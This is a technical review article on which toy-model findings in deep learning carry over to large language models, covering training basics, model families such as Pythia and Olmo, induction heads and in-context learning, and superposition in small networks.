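# Toy-Model Findings in Deep Learning: Which Held in Large Models and Which Misled

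## What counts as a toy model, and what it means for a finding to transfer

A toy model in deep learning is a setting simplified enough that researchers can solve it mathematically or inspect every part of it. It may be a small neural network, an artificial task or a mathematical limit that no computer could run. Researchers simplify mainly because of cost. A large language model has up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, learns from trillions of words and word fragments, and can occupy tens of thousands of processors during training. Its developer can usually afford to train it only once, and most outside researchers cannot afford to do so at all. A finding from a toy model *transfers* if it also holds in a large model.

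### How a neural network trains

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system down into an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. They point out that a researcher can record every number in the system at every moment of training. The system is still hard to understand because there are so many numbers and they interact.

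The architecture is how the network's computations are arranged. The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights, also called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A layer's *width* is the number of units in it.

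The task takes the form of a *loss*, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. *Gradient descent* lowers it step by step. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and each step moves every weight the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The *learning rate* η sets the step size. Training is slow when η is very small, and the loss fluctuates or diverges when η is too large. Many training recipes add *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

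Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be wasteful, so each step uses a *batch*, a small random sample of examples. One full pass through the data is an *epoch*. Learning rate, batch size and weight decay are *hyperparameters*, settings the researcher picks before training. After training, the researcher compares *training error*, the error on examples from the training data, with *test error*, the error on examples held out of training. A network with low training error and high test error has memorized its examples without learning the rule behind them.

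Most large language models are *transformers*. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of ordinary units that works on each token separately. In *pretraining*, the main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to reason.

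### Three kinds of toy model

Infinite width is an example of a mathematical limit. Nobody can build a network with infinitely many units per layer, but its equations are often simpler than those for a network with a thousand, because the random starting values of individual weights average out. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which works well for a real container of gas. However, taking a limit can remove what one wanted to study.

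Another kind of toy model is a small network trained on a synthetic task, such as modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 = 13. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output their sum on that clock. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, so a researcher can list them all, hold some back as a test and check every answer. A network of one or two layers can learn the task, and is small enough that researchers can hope to work out what each part computes.

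Another kind of toy model is a small standard network trained on a small dataset. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. A single graphics processor can train an image classifier on it in minutes to hours, so a laboratory can repeat the experiment hundreds of times with different settings. Not everyone would call this a toy model. Ziming Liu's February 2026 post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* sorts experiments by whether the network and the data are simple or complex, and it places an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 among the real systems because photographs are complex data. But a CIFAR-10 classifier is tiny compared with a language model and differs from it in almost every other respect.

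| | Modular addition, CIFAR-10 | Pretraining of a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | Dozens to thousands | About one |
| Targets | One right answer per example | Many plausible next tokens |
| Size | Thousands to tens of millions of weights | Billions to hundreds of billions |
| Optimizer | Often plain gradient descent with momentum, especially on images | Usually Adam or a relative, which adapts the step for each weight |
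| Architecture | One or two layers, or a convolutional image network | Dozens of transformer layers |
| Length of training | Often 10,000 to 100,000 steps on small batches | Hundreds of thousands of steps or more, on millions of tokens each |

Olmo 3, a pair of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is an example of the right-hand column. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained for one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of about 4 million. The last checkpoint that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists for that stage is step 1,413,814.

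Developers may include favoured documents more than once in training described as "one epoch". Still, *single-pass training*, in which the model sees nearly every example once, differs from the hundreds of passes common on CIFAR-10. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model memorizes in pretraining, researchers often train a finished model for several more epochs on a small dataset and measure the leakage. But repetition increases memorization, while a model usually soon forgets examples it saw only once, early in a single pass. The small-scale experiment therefore overestimates leakage from pretraining.

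The ambiguity of text matters as well. After "She opened the" many words could follow, and no model can know which one the writer chose. A common formula for the loss of a model with p parameters and d tokens of training data is

L(p, d) = ε + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The last two terms shrink as model and data grow; ε, the irreducible error, stays. In modular addition ε is zero, so a network can fit its training examples perfectly and then go on training for a long time. A language model in a single pass never reaches that state.

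Small models can also be more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the team used only four settings per size, the smooth relation between size and loss disappeared, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. So when a small experiment contradicts a large one, the small model may have been poorly tuned.

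### Four questions to put to a finding

People who ask whether a finding "holds at scale" can mean quite different things by it. It helps to ask separately:

1. Does the phenomenon appear in large models?
2. Does it have the same cause there?
3. Do the numbers carry over?
4. Does the finding help in practice?

These questions apply to nine findings: induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence); superposition (a layer representing more features than it has dimensions); the lazy regime (very wide networks whose weights barely change in training); the transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones; the gradient noise scale as a guide to batch size; lottery tickets (sparse subnetworks that train well alone); double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again as models grow); grokking (networks generalizing long after they memorize the training data);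 and neural collapse (a classifier's features converging on one point per class).

Whether a phenomenon appears in large models has to be measured, because an effect seen in small models may fade with size, and other effects may appear only in larger models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found that after about 65,000 training steps, their models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training text. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern.

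Showing that an effect has the same cause in a toy model and a large one is harder than showing that it appears in both. Liu cites a common complaint that even when a toy-model result carries over, "it may work for entirely different reasons". Liu suggests moving from the toy to the real system by changing one feature at a time. For example, if an effect appears both in a large image generator on CIFAR-10 and in a tiny network on two-dimensional points, a researcher can keep the large network and cut the data down to ten images, one per class. If the effect changes at one of these steps, that step points to the cause.

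Numerical predictions from small models can be accurate, but they can also be close to worthless even when the qualitative conclusion is sound. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that had used a thousandth of the compute. Lourie and colleagues compared putting a transformer's normalization step before each block with putting it after. They fitted the loss formula at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. The prediction for larger models depended on whether the two designs shared the same irreducible error. If they did, normalizing before the block stayed more efficient, but if each had its own, normalizing after it would eventually win at sizes beyond those tested. The team favoured normalizing before, partly because it did better in the range they had measured and was much easier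 to tune.

Practical use is also a separate question, because a rule can save money even if nobody can explain it, and a correct explanation may not change what engineers do. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Small models score no better than chance on some mathematics and coding tests, so for early decisions the team instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer.

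König and colleagues call whether a small model's result holds in a large one a question of *external validity*, a term from the social sciences for whether a result holds outside the setting of the experiment. They argue that no number of small experiments can settle this question and that someone has to run the larger one.

### How researchers check large models, and where the checks stop

Most checks use a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one team trained by a common recipe and released with *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from different moments of training. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is among the most widely used. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the team trained each size twice, once on a large English text collection and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Every model comes with 154 checkpoints.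 Within each version, the team used the same text, in the same order and with the same batch size, for all sizes, but set lower learning rates for larger models, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the largest. A researcher can run the same measurement on every checkpoint, without training anything, to see when an effect arises and whether it grows with size.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A result on Pythia is therefore weak evidence about capable models. Pythia's main successors are the Olmo families. Ettinger and colleagues released all checkpoints and training data for both sizes of Olmo 3. In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with 1,707 checkpoints between them. A trend line fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicts the benchmark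 average of the largest to within 0.3 points.

Checkpoints can show that two things arise together, but evidence about cause requires an intervention. The standard one is *ablation*, in which researchers switch off part of a network, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and see how its behaviour changes. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) applied targeted ablation to six language models. Some had attention heads that share part of their machinery to reduce the resources needed to run them. In these models, one or two heads produced most of a given behaviour, and removing them broke it. In models of comparable size with fully separate heads, the behaviour was spread across many heads and persisted after ablation. Six models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to attribute every failure of transfer to size.

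Most public checks of toy-model findings stop at 1 to 10 billion parameters. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) looked for larger models with checkpoints saved frequently during training, and ended up with models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a network's internal features, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers mainly validate their methods on models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, and that few open resources exist for models above 10 billion. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models and found that the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

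Cost explains much of this. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million. Examining a finished model is far cheaper than training one, but above about 70 billion parameters it still requires several linked machines and specialist engineering. A lack of suitable models is now a weaker excuse, because every checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model is public and fully open models are available at 70 billion.

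At frontier scale, the size of the largest models in use, outsiders depend on what the laboratories choose to report. OpenAI's researchers, for example, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but nobody outside the company can repeat the work because GPT-4's weights are not public. Developers of many proprietary models also keep the number of parameters secret, so readers of a report on one of these models cannot tell how large a model the researchers tested.

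## Induction heads and in-context learning

The first of the nine findings concerns *induction heads*. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation. Researchers at Anthropic discovered these heads in transformers with only two layers. The following year they proposed that induction heads also explain most *in-context learning* in large models, which is the ability to do better at a task by using earlier text in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

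Larger models do contain induction heads, but the proposal that these heads explain in-context learning has held up less well. In models above about a billion parameters, learning a task from examples in the prompt seems to depend mainly on other heads.

### How two heads copy a pattern

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match better. It then averages the values using these weights and uses the result to update the numbers that represent the current token. Researchers say the head *attends* to the tokens with the most weight.

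Suppose that a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. Two heads in different layers can predict that B comes next:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every token to the one just before it. At B, it adds a record that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for B from that record. The query at the second A matches the keys of tokens that came right after an A, so the head attends to B. This step is *prefix matching*.
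3. The value at B carries the identity of B, and the head's output raises the probability of B as the next token. This step is *copying*.

The circuit works for any A and B, even pairs that never occurred together in the training data, which a memorized table of common word pairs could not handle.

An ordinary model needs more than one layer to form an induction head. A head in the first layer computes the key for B from B alone, before any head has moved information between tokens, so the key contains no information about A. Such a head could match the second A to the first A, but it would then copy A instead of B.

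Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this account by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it:

k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this change, a single head can find the token that followed A. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired induction heads and became much better at using context, while ordinary one-layer models did neither. In two-layer models, the same improvement came earlier in training with smeared keys than without them.

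### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic discovered induction heads in 2021, in transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers. Leaving out the MLP layers simplified the mathematics enough that the team could work out from the weights alone what an induction head computes. They found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

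Nobody could read the weights of a large model in this way, so Olsson and colleagues used a behavioural test. They gave a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second occurrence of the sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first occurrence and raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorized phrases can't help the model predict them. The test detects copying but doesn't identify the circuit responsible.

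The team studied 34 models. Some were small transformers of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and some had smeared keys. The rest were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, since a model that uses its context well should predict the later token better.

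In every model with more than one layer, this gap opened abruptly early in training, a sudden change like grokking. In the full-scale models it opened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for the large ones. The gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before that window and about 0.4 afterwards. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump.

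The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test for cause, the team ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning by this measure came from induction heads. However, the team had no ablations for the full-scale models. It also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of these, so two changes that seem simultaneous could have happened some way apart. Olsson and colleagues were open about the difference, and graded their own evidence as follows:

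| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with ordinary units | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence while the model translated between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, such as month plus fruit. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few hand-picked heads cannot show how much of in-context learning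 induction heads account for. The team also noted that the bump might instead mark the point when heads in different layers first start to work together, with induction heads only one of several results.

The paper makes a modest claim, that induction heads exist and copy in models of every size, and a much stronger claim, that they account for most in-context learning. Later experiments have tested the two claims separately.

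### When induction heads form

If induction heads were an oddity of small models, one would expect their appearance to depend on model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for such a dependence and found none. They trained 29 usable models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters with various batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens a model can take in at once). They added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of the 35 they located the point in training where the best prefix-matching score began to climb, and fitted a formula:

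N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form, B is the batch size in sequences, and C is the context length in tokens. The formula omits model size, whose estimated effect was close to zero when the team included it (p = .97).

All the Pythia models have B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the three factors are about 573,000, 79 and 18, and their product is roughly 0.8 billion tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, training reaches that total at about step 390 of 143,000. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by about 55% but lowers the number of steps by about 23%, since each step covers twice as many tokens.

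The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is .986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because batch size and context length enter both counts. In a harder test, predicting the number of training steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch size and context length. These models are good evidence that size does not matter at that setting, but they provide little evidence about how batch size and context length act in large models.

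The formula does not fit the 2022 experiments well either. Olsson and colleagues' small models had a context length of 8,192 and processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For these values the formula gives 0.4 billion tokens, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. That context length is outside the range that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. Olsson and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads. So the constant 13.26 probably reflects one family of training recipes.

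Aoyama and colleagues' other experiments suggest that model size matters little because the formation of induction heads depends on the training text. They trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. If a repeated token had the same successor only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Natural text passes this threshold once the context is long enough, but no induction heads appeared with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Large models train on the same kind of repetitive text as small ones, so there is good reason to expect the same heads in them.

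### Two measures of in-context learning

Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this the *token-loss difference*. Most researchers instead mean *few-shot accuracy*, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly when the prompt contains a few worked examples of the task. For instance, the correct continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo".

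An induction head has no obvious use there, because "Cairo" does not occur in the prompt. Two other groups, Eric Todd and colleagues and Roee Hendel and colleagues, had already found a more suitable mechanism. Some attention heads produce a *function vector*, a list of numbers that represents the task, such as "give the capital". Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

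To find the heads that produce function vectors, Yin and Steinhardt followed a procedure from Todd and colleagues:

1. They record each head's average output over many prompts for one task.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with the average from step 1.
4. They measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. A head that raises it a lot is a *function vector head*.

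They did this for 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, 5–15% overlapped. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads in its model.

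This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of the high-scoring induction heads also ranked high as function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment *with exclusion*, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa.

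With this control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did serious harm, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, at 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so researchers who studied only very small models could easily have missed the difference.

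The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues' conclusion may therefore be broadly right for their own measure, but it does not hold for few-shot accuracy, which makes in-context learning useful in practice.

The way Yin and Steinhardt selected heads favours function vector heads in the comparison. They selected these by their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks are likely to matter when tested on such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and testing, but the tasks were still similar, so a different kind of experiment was also needed.

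### Training a model with little reason to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also left open the possibility that a model has to learn copying, through induction heads, before it can learn the more abstract skill that function vector heads perform. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and the reverse never happened. Ablating heads in a finished model cannot test this possibility, because the induction heads may have been needed only earlier in training.

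Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a token completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already occurred in the same context, HAPAX leaves that token out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens. The model still receives these tokens as input, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them by copying.

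The team trained two models of 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. After 5,000 steps, the normal model predicted the next token of a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, against 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with equally many tokens left out of the loss at random, scored 93.5%. So the HAPAX model copied badly because of which tokens were left out, rather than how many. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

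Tasks whose answer stands in the prompt suffered badly. At picking the first of three listed words, accuracy was 94.9% for the normal model and 19.1% for the HAPAX model. *Abstractive* tasks, where the model has to produce something new, were a different matter. The team tested 34 of them, including capitals, plurals and translation, with five examples in each prompt:

| Average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | Normal training | HAPAX |
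|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion, correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion, correct answer never among the examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The large leads for HAPAX in the second and fourth rows partly reflect the normal model's tendency to copy, and do not show that HAPAX models learn tasks better. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples, and a model can score well by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues removed this advantage by excluding examples that had the correct answer. But every answer in the prompt is then wrong, so copying lowers the score. With these examples excluded, the normal 1-billion-parameter model's score on sentiment classification fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

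The comparison is cleaner on tasks where the exclusion made almost no difference. On four linguistic tasks, such as forming the past tense, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 39.8% and the normal model 30.3%. On single-word translation, the scores were 6.1% and 4.3%. Both models also began to improve on abstractive tasks at about the same time in training, and the HAPAX model still developed function vector heads, so a sudden burst of strong induction heads is evidently not a necessary first step.

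The experiment also helps explain the 2022 result, because it shows that the sudden jump in the token-loss difference mostly reflects the ability to copy. In the normal model the jump came early in training, just as Olsson and colleagues had seen. In the HAPAX model the token-loss difference got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions where copying could not supply the right token, the jump disappeared from the normal model too.

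HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it, so the remaining induction may still help. The models are also small and briefly trained by current standards, and their accuracy was low on many tasks. Abilities that appear only in much stronger models could depend on copying in ways these tests would not detect.

### Ablations that point the other way

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text. They switched off the head with the highest induction score in each layer and tested the models on 19 simple tasks with ten examples per prompt. Accuracy fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% of its original level, respectively. When they switched off the same number of random heads instead, accuracy rose by 17.0% in the smallest model and fell by 4.2%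 and 4.0% in the other two. They also cite ablations by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova in which removing a few induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

Both results contradict Yin and Steinhardt less than they seem to. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurts performance if function vector heads are not spared, and Sabry and Belz describe no step that spares them. Yin and Steinhardt make the same point about Crosbie and Shutova's experiment. The choice of tasks also matters. Sabry and Belz's 19 tasks include choosing an item from a list in the prompt, a kind of task the HAPAX model did badly on. Their models also have at most 1 billion parameters, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter no more than random ones in models above that size.

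The 17% gain from switching off random heads suggests that the smallest model's results are noisy. The results at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters are more reliable. They show that heads with high induction scores contribute to few-shot accuracy in models of that size, but not whether they do so by copying or through function vectors. Distinguishing the two would require repeating the ablation with function vector heads left on, and reporting extractive and abstractive tasks separately.

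### Answers to the four questions

Induction heads also appear in large models. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they tested with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are still far larger, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the heads disappear as models grow.

Repetition in the training text probably leads to induction heads in models of every size, but the circuit may differ. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends one position later. They could not trace the full circuit in their large models. Induction heads account for much of the copying in in-context learning, but the evidence suggests they are not the main cause of few-shot learning in models above 1 billion parameters.

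Some of the measurements from small models carry over to large ones. The token-loss difference settles at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. When induction heads form also seems to be independent of model size, although the formula for it needs refitting for other training recipes. The relative importance of induction heads for few-shot accuracy does not carry over from the smallest models to larger ones.

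**Does the finding help in practice?** The random-token test needs little compute to find heads that copy, but using the finding to train better models has been less successful. Sabry and Belz tried this with *Bi-Induct*, which mixes short artificial snippets into the training text, such as 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. With equal compute, this strengthened induction heads in the two smaller models but made little difference on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on the 19 simple tasks. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9 (lower is better).

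## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study a network one unit at a time soon find *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to draw on paper. The explanation also motivated the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool meant to separate the features. Several laboratories have since built SAEs for some of the largest models in use.

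Superposition very probably occurs in large models, but there is much less evidence that sparse autoencoders recover the features those models use.

### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then to reconstruct the list. Each number x(i) stands for the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

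h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written w(i), is the direction that represents feature i. The bias b shifts each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is

L = Σ I(i) · (x(i) − x′(i))²

summed over all features and examples. The importance I(i) sets how much an error on feature i costs. A floppy-ear feature, for example, would be important to a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

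If feature j is active, it adds x(j) · (w(i)·w(j)) to the output for feature i. This contribution, called *interference*, is zero when the two features' directions are at right angles. Without the ReLU, interference always increases the loss by more than representing an extra feature reduces it, so the network represents only the m most important features.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference by setting it to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference. The remaining interference comes mostly from features that are active together, which is rare if features are sparse.

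### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has five equally important features to represent in a two-dimensional layer, and each feature is active with a small probability p. The network could give two features a dimension each and drop the other three. A dropped feature of strength x adds x² to the loss whenever it is active, and the average of x² is 1/3. Dropping three features therefore adds about 3 × p × 1/3 = p to the loss.

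Alternatively, the network could arrange all five directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Each direction then has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with the other two. Suppose one feature is active with strength x:

1. Its own output is x, which is correct.
2. The two far outputs receive −0.81x, and the ReLU sets them to zero.
3. The two neighbouring outputs are 0.31x when they should be zero.

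The squared error is 2 × 0.31² × x² ≈ 0.19x², or 0.064 on average. With five features, the total error is about 5 × p × 0.064 = 0.32p, a third of the error from dropping three. In a third arrangement, the network represents four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth.

| Arrangement | Features kept | Expected loss for small p |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 1.00p |
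| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 0.33p |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.32p |

These estimates leave out inputs with two or more active features, which add a loss term that grows with p². They also leave out how training adjusts the bias and the lengths of the directions, which reduces the pentagon's loss a little further.

The pentagon works well because most of its interference is negative. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound of 7.5 on the total squared overlap among five unit directions in a plane. The pentagon meets this bound exactly, and about seven-eighths of its total comes from negative overlaps.

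The trained networks followed the same order. Elhage and colleagues gave the five features different importances and varied the sparsity. When all features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five in a pentagon. In another experiment, they started from a pentagon of equal features and made one gradually rarer. The pentagon stretched, then suddenly collapsed into two opposite pairs with the rare feature dropped. The near-tie in the table explains why a fairly small change can do this, since dropping a rarer feature adds less error.

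### Which details belonged to the toy

When the toy model represented 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed separate groups with regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues called this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to their model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would.

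Later work supports this caution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. They associate the regular shapes with cases that have both few dimensions and few active features. For their much larger case, they treated the overlaps as random noise, and this approximation predicted the trained networks' loss well.

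They also found a threshold. Below a critical width the network drops some features entirely, even though all are equally useful, and above it the network represents every feature. The critical width grows in proportion to

E · log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this is about 265, up to a constant factor. On both sides of the threshold the network represented more features than it had dimensions, so superposition does not depend on the polytopes. The shapes also change with the data. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which correlated features form clusters and rings instead. (The regular arrangement of class features in the last layer of a classifier is a separate finding, neural collapse.)

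Elhage and colleagues checked the toy model against what was known about real networks. In real networks, as in the toy model, some units in a layer respond to one thing while others are polysemantic. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. The first block of ordinary units in a language model is extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if those units distinguish rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German.

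These comparisons are encouraging but fairly weak tests, since researchers already knew the facts in question. Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are at right angles, each aligned with one unit. Rotating both directions by 45° makes both units respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one unit even when the layer has more than enough units to represent each feature separately. A more demanding test would be to check Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their units for each token, have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

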